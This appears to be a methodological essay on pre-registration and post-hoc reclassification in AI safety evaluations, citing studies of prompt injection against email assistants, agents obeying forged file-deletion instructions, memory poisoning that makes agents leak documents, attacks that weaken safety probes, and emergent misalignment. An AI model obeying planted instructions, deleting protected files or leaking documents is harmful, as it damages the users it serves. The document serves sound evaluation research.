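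The same approach works for the earlier example of eight models, in which moving one model out of the group of five reasoning models lowered the p-value from 0.14 to 0.03. The correct value depends on how many of the five the evaluator would have been willing to move. If only that one model's label was ever in doubt, 2 of the 70 possible outcomes give a perfect split, and 0.03 is right. Each additional model the evaluator could have moved adds 2 more outcomes. With two such models the p-value is 0.06, and with all five it is 0.14, the same as before the change.

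Devezer and colleagues are right that an unplanned analysis can be valid. But correcting for a category change made after seeing the results requires knowing how many labels could have been changed, and an evaluator who has already seen the results will have trouble judging that. A list of doubtful labels, registered in advance, would provide that number.

### Four kinds of change

Changing a model's category after seeing the results is easier to justify if the evaluator would have made the same change had the result gone the other way, if the same rule applies to every model, and if someone can check that rule on new data.

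Outsiders can rarely answer the first question directly. Rubin discusses an example from Mayo and the statistician David Cox, in which a researcher switches from analysing *y* and *x* to analysing their logarithms. The p-value needs no correction if the logarithms fit the assumptions better, but it does need one if the researcher picked them because they gave a more significant result. Rubin points out that both can be true at once, and then the answer depends on the researcher's private reasons. The other two questions are easier because they concern things outsiders can inspect.

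*Correcting a scoring bug* is the easiest change to defend. When Gringras's program wrongly counted the pronoun "I" as an answer, anyone could confirm the mistake by reading the responses, and the corrected program could rescore every model. As with the DNA match, the same data both revealed the error and proved it. But corrections can bias the results if evaluators look for bugs selectively. Suppose a program records 40 successful attacks in 200 runs, but four of those are errors and it misses four other successes. The recorded rate of 20% is therefore correct. An evaluator who dislikes that figure and rereads only the 40 recorded successes will remove the four false ones, leave out the four that were missed, and report 18%. Rereading all the runs, or a random sample of them, for every model avoids this bias.

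*Adding runs to a borderline model* can bias its label, even though more data should give a better estimate. Suppose a model counts as vulnerable if at least 25% of attacks succeed, and its true rate is exactly 25%. With 20 runs, it has a 41% chance of being wrongly labelled resistant. If the evaluator adds 20 more runs whenever the first 20 contain five or six successes, and pools the results, the chance rises to 54%. If the evaluator also adds runs after three or four successes, the chance is 44%, so most of the distortion comes from adding runs only for models at or just above the threshold. An evaluator who would not have added runs for a model just below the threshold fails the first two questions.

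According to Mayo, many Bayesians think that nine successes in 40 runs mean the same thing whether the evaluator planned 40 runs or stopped there because the label had changed. Mayo replies that the assessment may be the same in both cases, but the evaluator is more likely to reach it wrongly when a change of label determines when to stop.

*Adding a category for unforeseen behaviour* is often the only way to describe what happened. The evaluator of the email assistants could add "leaves the file in a draft", as long as someone searches every model's runs for drafts. The category would be hard to object to as a description, but it becomes doubtful when it moves models out of "vulnerable" in the headline result, or when the evaluator uses the same runs, rather than runs of new models, to claim that a certain kind of training causes the behaviour.

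A reclassification is easier to trust when it weakens the author's case. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) changed a task in eight ways to rule out possible explanations for why language models failed to work out a rule from examples. The models failed every time, but in the eighth version the question turned out to be unanswerable from the data. Aguilar Martín "recorded rather than counted" that result, leaving seven results in support of the argument instead of eight.

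*Moving a cut-off* is the hardest change to justify, because there is usually no fact that would make the old one wrong. In the example of the ten models, the scores don't show that 25% is a more accurate definition of "vulnerable" than 10%, and new data couldn't show it either. Applying the new cut-off to all ten models doesn't help, since the evaluator chose it knowing where all ten would fall.

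However, a cut-off can rest on a mistaken calculation. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a program could tell from a language model's internal activity which of two unchosen paths continued. The tests came in pairs with opposite answers, and Sion at first assumed that guessing would get both right 25% of the time. Simulations showed that the figure could reach 50%, for example if a program always gives opposite answers within a pair and so gets either both right or both wrong. Before collecting the data for that test, Sion switched to scoring each answer separately against 50%. The score was 52.1%, which was not significant. The correction would have been sound even if the mistake had been found after the results were in, because the reason for it came from the simulations and not from the scores.

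### Relabelling without knowing the results

If the problem is that the person relabelling a model knows the results, someone who has not seen them can do it instead. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argued for wider use of blind analysis, in which researchers settle their methods on altered data before seeing the real result. *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that this takes at least two people, one to alter the data and one to design the analysis. Blind analysis allows more freedom than a fixed plan. For example, *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* reports that at the BABAR experiment, reviewers examined analyses and physicists changed them while the results were still hidden.

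In a safety evaluation, a colleague could replace the models' names with codes, shuffle the runs, and pass them to reviewers who don't know the hypothesis. The reviewers would decide whether each draft email counts as a successful attack. Blinding works less well for categories used as predictors, because someone deciding whether a model is a "reasoning" model has to know which model it is, and may already have heard how it performed.

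Blinding can also fail. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an attempt to have an AI reviewer check a result without knowing it. The prompt itself contained no figures, but it listed files for the reviewer to use, and two of them stated the figures. Even when blinding works, it does not remove self-interest. *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (2020) shows, with theory and simulations, that analysts who can't see the outcomes but want a particular answer can introduce about as much bias as analysts who can see them. Reviewers who guess that the sponsor wants low attack rates could count every doubtful case as a failed attack without knowing which model produced it.

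A rule fixed in advance for ambiguous cases removes discretion over how to classify them. The specimen protocol has such a rule for assistants that send only part of the file. These rules cover only foreseen cases, but a plan can also include a default for unforeseen behaviour, such as keeping its registered score in the headline result and describing it separately. *Multi-Stage Registration* proposes registering the study in stages, so that a change made before the analysis leaves a record of when and why the researcher made it.

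### Testing the new categories on other models

An evaluator can also develop categories on some models and test them on others. Similarly, particle physicists who use early data to define an analysis must leave those data out of the final result to call the analysis fully blind, as *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) explains.

Testing on held-back models can still produce false positives if the evaluator sorts those models by the same scores used in the test. Gao and colleagues tried this with their random data. They found clusters in one half, assigned the other half to those clusters, and tested only the second half, but the false-positive rate was still extremely high. An evaluator who sorts new models into "vulnerable" and "resistant" by attack success rate learns nothing from finding that the groups' attack success rates differ, because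 the sorting created the difference. To test whether reasoning models are more vulnerable, the evaluator must classify the new models from their documentation before attacking them.

Gao and colleagues offer a correction that needs no second data set. It compares the observed difference only with differences from other possible data sets that would have produced the same clusters. The correction therefore works only if the clusters came from an algorithm whose output on other data can be worked out, which rules out cases where an evaluator regrouped the models by judgement.

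Shared training can give models from one family almost the same weaknesses, as in Chang and colleagues' study, so these models are not independent test cases. Suppose an evaluator registers a prediction about which four of eight new models will be vulnerable, and exactly four turn out to be vulnerable. If the models are independent, a random guess has a 1 in 70 chance of being right. If they come in four pairs that always behave alike, the evaluator only has to guess which two pairs are vulnerable, and the chance is 1 in 6.

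The evaluator should therefore hold back whole model families and count families as well as models. Aguilar Martín had a similar problem with repeated attempts that shared the same data. One model family wrote the correct rule in 105 of 111 attempts, or 95%. When each group of related attempts was counted once, and as correct only if every attempt in it was correct, the result was 50 of 56, or 89%, with a 95% interval from 78 to 96%. Few safety evaluations include enough unrelated families for an interval even that narrow.

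A new pre-registered study gives the clearest answer, because its plan includes the new categories. It costs more and takes longer, and the provider may withdraw some of the original models before it starts. New attacks on the same eight models would show whether their labels are stable, but researchers would need to test new models to learn whether reasoning models in general are more vulnerable.

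### Disagreements about facts and about error

More evidence could settle some disputes over a changed label, such as whether a program misread an answer, how many labels were in doubt, or whether new models fit the pattern. In the dispute about stopping rules, however, both sides can agree on the result of every run and still disagree about whether the procedure's error rate affects what the runs show.

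Other disputes are about which errors matter most. A company choosing an email assistant could lose confidential files if a vulnerable model is labelled resistant, but would only miss a good product if a resistant model is labelled vulnerable. The company could sensibly move a model to "vulnerable" on any credible suspicion and require new data before moving one out of that category. If a researcher were trying to show that most models are vulnerable, the same rule would bias the results towards that claim.

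Rubin thinks fixed procedures suit industrial quality control, where testers understand their methods well and know the consequences of each kind of error. A routine check before a model's release can come close to those conditions, but evaluators testing a new kind of attack for the first time are still finding out what the categories should be.

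## How should post-hoc changes be reported beside the headline result?

An evaluator who changes a category after testing, even for a good reason, still has to tell readers about it. Many readers see only the abstract, so a full account in an appendix won't help someone who has read only that "7 of 10 models are vulnerable". Evaluators report such changes in several ways, from printing two results side by side to removing a figure altogether, and some of these inform readers of the abstract much better than others.

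### Printing both results

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured how often language models invent references. One prompt asked for at least two academic citations, and another asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. The lengths had to be similar because a longer answer has more room for invented references, even when the prompt doesn't request any. Naboulsi decided in advance that a difference of at least 5 percentage points between the two prompts would show that the request for citations caused models to invent references.

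A program looked up each citation in several databases, and a language model with web access reviewed those the program couldn't confirm. The registered procedure accepted every citation the program marked as real. On the new data these marks proved unreliable, so Naboulsi had 6,852 of those citations judged again. The table shows the estimated share of answers containing an invented citation, for models trained beyond the base stage.

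| Prompt | Registered procedure | Corrected procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for citations | 57.28% | 73.80% |
| Asks for a long answer | 44.65% | 45.45% |
| Difference (from unrounded figures) | 12.64 points | 28.35 points |

The correction raised the first row by more than 16 points and the second by less than one, because answers to the citation prompt contained more of the doubtful citations. The difference between the rows passes the 5-point threshold with or without the correction, so the verdict stays the same, but the corrected difference is more than twice as large. Naboulsi reports both differences in the abstract and says which procedure produced each, so a reader who distrusts the correction can use the smaller one.

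The same abstract discloses less about the study's largest effect. Asking for citations changed the trained models' behaviour far more than the base models', and the abstract gives the gap as 47.8 points. This is the corrected figure. The registered figure, 33.5 points, appears only in the body of the paper, so a reader of the abstract could easily mistake 47.8 for the registered result.

Reporting only the original result can also mislead readers. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested whether AI agents obey forged instructions to delete files. The scoring rule, fixed before data collection, counted a deletion only if the path written in the command included the full protected path. If the protected folder was /workspace/project, an agent that tried to delete everything in /workspace passed. Under this rule, the average rate across 29 model endpoints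 was 1.21%. After seeing the data, Leong chose a rule that also counted parent folders, which raised the average to 12.9%. Counting every attempted deletion raised it to 20.2%.

The first version of the paper reported only the 1.21% rate. The abstract of the October 2026 version reports all three rates and when the first two rules were chosen. Readers can see that the 1.21% came from the planned measure, and that this measure missed most of the commands that would have destroyed the protected files.

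Evaluators can also report the verdict from the registered analysis beside the verdict after a post-hoc change. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, studied what happens when the software around an agent drops the oldest part of a conversation. In all 200 test episodes with the full history, the model correctly used a fact it had seen earlier. When the software had dropped the fact and the model couldn't look it up again, it succeeded in only 15 of 200, about what guessing would achieve. Under the registered rule, the hypothesis counted as "supported" only if two statistical methods agreed. One of them hit a limit of 100 calculation steps just before finishing, so the analysis returned "inconclusive". After reading the results, Lencevicius raised the limit to 1,000 and the label became "supported". A second hypothesis changed label in the same way after another fix to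 the code.

The paper's results section includes both the old and new labels, but its abstract omits the old ones. The omission does little harm here, since nobody would doubt a fall from 200 to 15. It would have mattered a great deal if the data had been close to the threshold and the choice of software setting had determined the label.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) gives two columns of p-values in its abstract. The study ran AI code reviewers three times on each of eight pieces of code with a planted defect. One reviewer found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If the 24 runs were independent, the p-value would be 0.017. But three runs on the same code tend to give the same answer, so Kwon also compared the reviewers on each piece of code. The first did better on five pieces, and they tied on the other three. If the reviewers were equally good, the chance that all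 five differences would favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 0.0625.

Kwon's abstract gives 0.017 beside 0.0625 and concludes that none of the comparisons is significant. Nobody who reads the whole abstract will overestimate the result, but it is more than a thousand words long and many people will not finish it.

### What a table of deviations adds

A study can have more changes than its abstract can list. Lencevicius lists them in a table with 13 rows and three columns: what changed (usually with the reason), the dated record of the decision, and the effect on the paper. Most of the changes had little or no effect. For example, one of 9,680 episodes failed because the provider's service was temporarily unavailable, and the plan already allowed for running it again.

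One row, however, determines whether a registered prediction about ARC-AGI-3 was correct. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive games whose rules the agent has to discover. On four of these games, the same model averaged 9.24 points out of 100 with one version of the surrounding software and 71.83 with another. Lencevicius changed the software one component at a time to see how much of the gap each explained. One prediction was that at least half of the gap would come from sending the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new request.

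Some runs ended early because the model used up its output limit while trying to summarise the conversation. On 10 October 2026, Lencevicius raised the limit and replaced one of these runs, which had scored 71.43, with a new one that scored 18.06. The returned reasoning explains 57% of the gap with the new run and 35% with the old one, and the prediction holds only with the new run. The table records both outcomes, and that when the rule changed, the author already knew how many levels the old run had cleared.

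The abstract gives the 57% and includes a warning that it depends on a single run, but omits that the original rules would have reversed the verdict. It could have briefly added "or 35% under the original rules" after the headline figure.

Without the column for effects, "raised the summary limit" would look like routine maintenance. The column also helps when the list gets long. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, accumulated 126 entries, filling about 13 of the paper's 72 pages. Leong moved them to a separate file and kept a shorter table that gives the current status of every claim withdrawn, downgraded or corrected. Readers can see which claims still stand in the table and check how they changed in the file.

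### Status labels and who decides them

Labelling each analysis as registered or exploratory helps readers of an abstract only if the labels appear there. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, the study of arithmetic in language models, describes one result in its abstract as coming from "a post hoc map", so readers know to treat that result with caution. The abstract also reports that the first version of a key test failed its control and had to be replaced. Readers can't learn from a label what the registered analysis found, so a label works best beside the registered number.

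Labels can also be wrong. In the memory-poisoning paper, Leong had marked two results about a classifier as pre-registered. The data collection may have been planned, but none of the project's 14 registrations covered the classifier or how it was tested, so the results are now labelled exploratory. Other results followed their registration but missed the registered criterion. The original scheme had no label for these, and at least one was marked "preregistered", which a reader could mistake for success. Leong added the label "directional" for them.

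Authors have an interest in how their own results are labelled, so a rule fixed in advance makes the label more credible. Leong had signed a commitment never to raise a result's status because of a post-hoc analysis. It applied to an experiment that tested whether an attacker's planted instruction could make an agent leak a document without the agent first retrieving the instruction from its memory in a logged step. No such leak occurred in 50 successful attacks on one model or 62 on another. For the experiment to count as a success, the upper confidence bound on the rate of such leaks had to be 0.10 or lower for each model separately.

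Because many attacks reused the same scenario, Leong counted scenarios instead of attacks. With zero exceptions, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is 0.121 for the first model's 28 scenarios and 0.104 for the second's 33, so both miss the target. Pooling the models gives 35 distinct scenarios and an upper bound of 0.099, which would just meet the target. The plan had not included pooling, so the result stayed "directional". Leong mentions the pooled figure in the abstract and says it "is not credited".

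Naboulsi had two ways to test the prediction that further training would increase invented citations most on questions about real but obscure work. One treated training as a scale with four stages, and the other compared models before and after it. An earlier draft reported whichever test was significant, which nearly doubles the 5% risk of a false positive. The final rule required both to be significant. After Naboulsi added three models to the original twelve, the before-and-after test became significant but the four-stage test did not, so the abstract reports that the prediction failed.

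Naboulsi registered a null-result title to use if invented citations on obscure questions rose by less than 10 points during training. They rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, so the condition was not met, but the prediction about where the rise would be steepest failed. Naboulsi kept a title that makes no claim either way. More people read a paper's title than its abstract, and the registered condition covered only one way the hypothesis could fail.

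### Which way the verdicts moved

A long list of changes is more worrying if they all favour the authors. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, give enough detail to check whether theirs do. They compared probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, with other ways of detecting harmful requests or unsafe answers. They locked their criteria on 17 April 2026 and described later changes in a series of addenda. Several of the scores below are AUROCs, which measure how well a detector separates two groups, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

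| Change after the lock | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| The software allowed models to lose 5 to 15% on three ability tests, where the plan allowed less than 2% | None: Llama 3.1 passes and Qwen3 fails under either limit |
| The researchers corrected a score that had been reversed | The probe's lead over a language-model judge on Qwen3 shrank from 0.818 to 0.030 |
| They compared the probe with a detector that looks only at the length of the answer | The probe stayed ahead on one model out of four |
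| They attacked the probes with a stronger method | Ten wins for the probes became ties |

The first row looks the most suspicious, because looser limits make the test easier to pass. The test checks whether removing the signal a probe relies on damages the model's other abilities. Llama's maths score rose from 76% to 81%, so the looser limit made no difference there. Qwen3's fell from 25% to 22%, a relative loss of 12%, which exceeds even the looser 10% limit for that test. Li and colleagues report the looser limits along with the outcome under the original ones, so readers can see whether the change mattered.

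The other three changes all made the probes look worse, which partly supports the argument in the paper's subtitle, "Harmful-Input Detection Does Not Validate Behavioural Safety". The same changes would be reassuring in a paper whose main purpose was to promote probes. A list of the changes therefore has to show whether each one helped or hurt the paper's claim, which can differ from whether it helped the method being tested.

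The registered version of the attack in the last row took 10 steps and lowered the AUROC by an average of 7.2 points across all scenarios. The stronger version took 20 steps, aimed directly at the labels, and lowered it by an average of 50.6 points in the one scenario where the researchers used it. Because the two averages cover different scenarios, part of the difference may not come from the attack. A win became a tie if the AUROC fell by at least 15 points, and all ten tested cases met that threshold. This reduced the probes' wins from 25 to 15 of the 60 comparisons.

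Li and colleagues say in an appendix that they chose the stronger attack after the lock. The abstract reports that the attacks reversed the probes' rankings, but mentions neither the lock nor the addenda. The result is true, but someone who reads only the abstract cannot tell that the registered attack was much weaker.

### When a figure should go

Disclosing a post-hoc change makes sense only if the figure is still worth reporting. Leong concluded that one result in the memory-poisoning paper was not. Earlier drafts reported that a detector trained on open-weight models had caught 365 of 405 attacks on frontier models and raised false alarms in 129 of 560 other sessions. But no script in the project produced these numbers, no file contained them, and the names of the two models did not appear in any of the results.

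One draft nevertheless described the figures as "artifact-backed". The next disclosed that nobody could regenerate them, but kept them in the list of contributions and the conclusion, on the reasoning that disclosing the problem had fixed it. Leong later rejected this reasoning, because telling readers that a number is unverifiable does not make it usable. The current version gives the figures only in a withdrawal notice. The abstract no longer relies on them, and a note above it lists what was removed, for readers of the earlier version.

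Leong did keep two other results whose raw logs are missing, each based on 20 sessions, but marks them as impossible to regenerate and uses neither in a table or a headline claim. This seems sensible, since a caveat can protect readers much more easily when the result is a side remark than when it supports the conclusion. Li and colleagues similarly excluded some of their agreement figures because they could not recover the human labels behind them.

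It is appropriate to withdraw a number that nobody can trace or reproduce, but not a registered result that an evaluator can reproduce and no longer likes. If Leong had deleted the 1.21% figure from the study of forged instructions because 12.9% was a better measure of the danger, readers could not have seen how much the result depended on the scoring rule.

### How "7 of 10 models" should read

Suppose an evaluator registers 25% as the threshold for "vulnerable" and then tests ten email assistants with 200 attacks each. Five models reach the threshold. The evaluator then decides to also count attacks that left the marked file in a draft, as in the earlier example, and two more models reach the threshold.

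A tempting abstract would say: "In a pre-registered test of ten email assistants, seven were vulnerable to prompt injection." The test was pre-registered and seven models are vulnerable under the new definition, but anyone reading the sentence will assume that the registered definition gave seven. An honest version takes more space:

> We tested ten email assistants with 200 prompt-injection attacks each. Under the registered definition, which requires the assistant to send a marked file to the attacker, five of the ten were vulnerable (at least 25% of attacks succeeded). After seeing the results, we rescored all ten models, also counting attacks that left the file in a draft awaiting the user's approval. This raised model F from 12% to 31% and model H from 19% to 27%, making seven of ten vulnerable. The broader definition can only raise the rates, and we treat this second result as exploratory.

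The registered count comes first because the evaluator could not have adjusted it. The rates for F and H show that F changed a great deal while H barely crossed the threshold. The last sentence matters because a definition that only adds successes can only move models from resistant to vulnerable, so the direction of the change is not evidence that the evaluator was strict.

If there is room for only one sentence, it could read "Five of ten models were vulnerable under the registered definition, and seven under a broader one chosen after testing." A title or press release should give the registered figure of five, or no figure.

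Changes to the list of models should be reported the same way, because they alter the total as well as the count. In the study of forged instructions, Leong lists 14 of 15 models as resistant in one test and adds in brackets "13/14 at lock time". "14 of 15" alone would not have shown that the panel had grown.

### What a reader needs to recompute the result

Readers can easily check the 35% in the ARC-AGI-3 study because Lencevicius published the score of the discarded run. Before the returned reasoning was added, the model scored 18.06, 100, 14.29 and 12.95 on the four games, an average of 36.32. Replacing the 18.06 with the discarded run's 71.43 raises the average to 49.67. The average with the returned reasoning was 71.83 and the whole gap was 62.59 points, so the share is (71.83 − 49.67)/62.59, or 35%.

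To make this possible in a safety evaluation, the evaluator has to publish at least:

- the registered rule in its original wording, with a date that an outsider can check
- one row for every run, including those excluded or replaced, with the model, the attack, and the score under both the registered and the final rule
- the original and final category of every model, with the reason for any change and what the evaluator knew when making it
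- the formula or code that turns the rows into the headline result

If a language model scored the answers, the rows must include its original verdicts, because running it again may not reproduce them. Naboulsi's judge relied on web searches, and partway through the study it began to gather less evidence and to label more citations as invented. Rerunning it today would not repeat the original scoring. Readers also need the answers themselves to check whether the judge was right.

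The paper on forged instructions meets only part of this standard. Its abstract makes clear which scoring rule came first, but Leong released no code or data and withdrew an earlier statement that they were available, so readers can compare 1.21% with 12.9% but cannot recompute either. Evaluators who keep their attacks private can still release the table of runs with a number in place of each attack, so readers can recalculate how many models were vulnerable under the registered rule.

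## Does pre-registration make findings more reliable, and how common is it?

The main reason to register a plan and account for every change to it is that the results should be more trustworthy. This is hard to test because researchers seldom know the true answer to the question they are studying. Psychologists have mostly tested it indirectly, by looking at how often published studies support their own hypotheses.

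### Comparisons in psychology

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports, which a journal accepts before the results exist, with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Some simple arithmetic shows why 96% is suspicious. Suppose a fraction *t* of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, and a test detects a true effect with probability *w*, which statisticians call its power. At the 5% significance level, the expected share of positive results is

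*t* × *w* + (1 − *t*) × 0.05

If half the hypotheses in a field are true and its studies have 80% power, about 43% of results will be positive. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of results would be positive. A rate of 96% therefore suggests that many negative results went unpublished or that researchers turned them into positive ones.

The 44% is harder to interpret because it would fit either a field where half the hypotheses are true and the power is 83%, or one where three-quarters are true and the power is 57%. A lower share of positive results also doesn't show that those results are correct.

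We can't credit the whole difference to the registered plan either. A registered report also gets an early review, which may improve the design, and a promise of publication, which could explain the gap by itself. Suppose researchers run 100 studies and 44 give positive results. If journals publish all 44 but only two of the 56 negative ones, 96% of the published results will be positive, even if nobody changed an analysis. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt. Scheel and colleagues think the likely explanation is less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both, but their comparison cannot separate the two.

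Another team of psychologists studied pre-registration, excluding registered reports. They took 193 studies that had earned a badge or prize for pre-registration and matched each with a study from the same year that cited many of the same works but had no registered plan.

| Measure | Pre-registered | Not pre-registered |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size (as a correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
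| Reported results with an error that changes the conclusion | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Studies that calculated the sample size they needed | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

The team had predicted a difference on every row, but only the differences on the last two were statistically significant. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) had earlier found fewer positive results in pre-registered work, 64% against 79%. However, they grouped registered reports with plain pre-registrations, so the promise of publication that comes with registered reports may have contributed to the gap.

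The near tie on the first row is weaker evidence against pre-registration than it seems, because the team counted results differently in the two groups. For the pre-registered studies, they counted the first result in the paper that tested each registered hypothesis. The other studies had no list of hypotheses, so the team counted nearly every result in the results section. This is probably why their figure for ordinary studies is 68%, while Scheel and colleagues found 96%.

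The method also misses registered hypotheses that a paper omits without saying so, because they have no result to match. If a researcher registers four hypotheses, finds support for two, and leaves out one of the failures, the share of positive results comes out as 67% instead of 50%. A badge or a prize showed that a plan existed, but the comparison did not measure how closely the researchers had followed it.

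Even the larger samples may have another cause. Researchers who choose to register may be more careful in general. The pre-registered studies also appeared in more prominent journals, with an average impact factor of 4.1 against 3.0, whose editors may require larger samples. Isolating the effect of registration would require randomly assigning researchers to register or not.

The team's registered plan for their own comparison included hypotheses that predicted no effect, but they left these out after realising that including them made the two groups less comparable. They report the result both ways, and the difference between the groups is negligible in each (p = .96 and p = .98).

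### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can give them questions with known answers and check whether a procedure produces a false result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah used this approach in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* to test a new form of pre-registration.

Researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument, for instance to classify documents, can adjust the prompt or the temperature until they get the answer they want, and only then register a plan. A proposed protocol is meant to prevent this. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the study on the first eligible model to come out. Because that model did not exist when the plan was registered, the researcher could not have tuned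 the prompt to it.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. Otherwise the researcher could skip a model that produced an unwelcome result and call the next one the first eligible model. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable answers.

They tested the protocol on two tasks. In the first, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before the public had access to capable language models, so the researchers assumed that none were written by AI. In the second, for each of 100 pairs of consecutive days, a model read what a person had eaten and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day has fewer calories about half the time, so a study that found it lower more often than that would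 be reporting a false effect.

The 11 configurations differed in the wording of the prompt, the use of examples, the sampling settings, and whether the model received items singly or in batches of ten. One prompt included a hint that polished or generic writing could be a sign of AI. The researchers ran every configuration on 14 models released before pre-registration and later on six released after it. Whenever a configuration produced a false result, they checked whether it also did so on the next model released.

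| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% | 50% |
| Counted as a false result | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False results, all 20 models | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Repeated on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| Share of all usable combinations of model and configuration that gave a false result | 12% | 24% |

The last row, calculated from the scores in the paper, shows how often a configuration that had just given a false result gave another on the next model. In the food-diary task this happened 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% for all configurations, so a false result on one model was almost no help in predicting whether the same configuration would give one on the next.

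The reason is probably the low threshold. A program that answered at random would label the later day as lower in at least 53 of 100 pairs in 31% of runs. It would therefore produce many false results, 69% of which would fail to recur. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59 of 100 pairs, and only two of the 44 false results reached that level. Most of the 44 may therefore have been noise. The protocol does remove noise, but repeating the test on the same model with new food diaries might do so too. The experiment doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the model being new.

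In the peer-review task, some false results seem to have come from the configuration itself. A configuration that had produced a false result on one model was about twice as likely as the average configuration to produce one on the next. When the reviews came in batches of ten, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 3% of them as AI-written. The next release, Claude Opus 4.6, also labelled 3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after it labelled 13%. The pattern ended with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which labelled none. A researcher who had registered the batch prompt after testing Gemini 3 Flash would have had a false result confirmed on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from a different company.

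### The registered run

Those totals mix old and new models. Thomas and colleagues registered the strictest test on AsPredicted on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had given a false result on the model released just before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20.

Seven cases are very few, so the 95% Wilson interval for six out of seven is wide, from 49% to 97%. Even this interval is valid only if the cases are independent, which is doubtful because all seven compare the same two models.

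The study also departed slightly from its plan. All seven false results came from GPT-5.4, which was released shortly before the registration but was missing from the registered list of pilot models. The researchers disclose the addition and say it does not affect the confirmatory analysis. Based on their scores, starting from the previous release, GPT-5.3, would have given five false results, and all five failed on Grok 4.20. Adding GPT-5.4 therefore did not make the protocol look better.

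To check that the safeguard did not also block true results, the researchers resampled the food diaries so that the later day really was lower in 55 to 95% of pairs. The next model detected these true effects about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. The median wait from a randomly chosen date to the next eligible release would also have been short, at about ten days.

### What the protocol leaves unprotected

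A researcher could secretly register several plans and publish only the one that succeeds. If each plan independently had a 27% chance of giving a false result on the next model, at least one of five would do so 80% of the time. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, but a researcher could use several registries.

Waiting for a new model without committing to a plan offers little protection against false results. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a false result with at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher free to search them would usually have found such a result.

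The protocol also can't correct a mistake that affects every model. If a scaffold leaves out the answer options, as in Gringras's study, the next model won't receive them either. A judge that misclassifies long refusals as partial compliance will probably misclassify the next model's too.

For safety evaluations, the main limit of the protocol is that it tests future models. The evaluator of the ten models could register a threshold of 25% and apply it to the next models that companies release. This would fairly test whether the extra training helps in general, but a company would not learn whether the assistant it uses today is vulnerable. And if an attack fails on the new model, the first result may still have been correct, because the developer may have fixed the weakness in the meantime.

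### Selected questions and registered questions

An experiment on emergent misalignment suggests how much the choice of questions can affect a result. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers was 6% on the 48 questions Betley and colleagues had pre-registered, and 20% on another eight they chose afterwards because these showed interesting behaviour.

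The selected questions gave a rate more than three times as high as the questions chosen beforehand. Someone who saw only the 20% could easily conclude that the model gives a harmful answer to one question in five, but on the questions chosen beforehand it did so for about one in seventeen. The selection made the problem look larger, but the finding itself does not depend on the selection, since a model trained on secure code did not show the behaviour.

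The 14-point gap only roughly measures the effect of selection, because the two sets may also differ in subject and wording. Asking the eight questions again and scoring only the new answers would show how much of the 20% was luck, but it would not make those questions representative of what users ask.

Partly to avoid this problem, Schreiber and Goldstein built a broader test of 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, such as deception and power-seeking. They found the effect again in GPT-4o. They also trained 12 open-source models, each with two random seeds, and counted a model as affected if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. Two of the 12 models were affected with the first seed and five with the second. Only two were affected with both seeds, so they report that two models showed the effect consistently. A team that ran both seeds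 but published only the second could have reported five.

### What official bodies recommend

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a practice it calls "preregistration". Before staff get access to a new model, they write, review and approve the planned experiments and a draft of the report. The plan covers the risk being studied, the tasks, the baselines, the scoring, the analysis and the headline statements they expect to make.

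Drafting the headline in advance is a constraint, much like the title Naboulsi prepared for a null result. But the institute gives mostly practical reasons for it. Companies often give evaluators little time before a release, so the staff want to settle what the report will look like and leave time for quality checks. The institute does not mention filing the plan in a public registry, and without a public record outsiders can't compare the report with the plan.

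The plan also leaves out the final prompts, setup and hyperparameters (settings such as temperature), because staff adjust these after they get access. Thomas and colleagues' 11 configurations varied in these same ways. The AI Security Institute reduces the risk by adjusting them on one set of tasks and testing on another, but an evaluator could still run several setups on the test tasks and report only one.

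As a long-term goal, the institute also hopes to attach a set of evaluations to each dangerous capability and define in advance which results would cross the threshold.

Its description of pre-registration reappears almost word for word in *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The glossary entry describes pre-registration as "considered best practice" in AI evaluation, but the working sections, which explain the process step by step, do not include it as a step.

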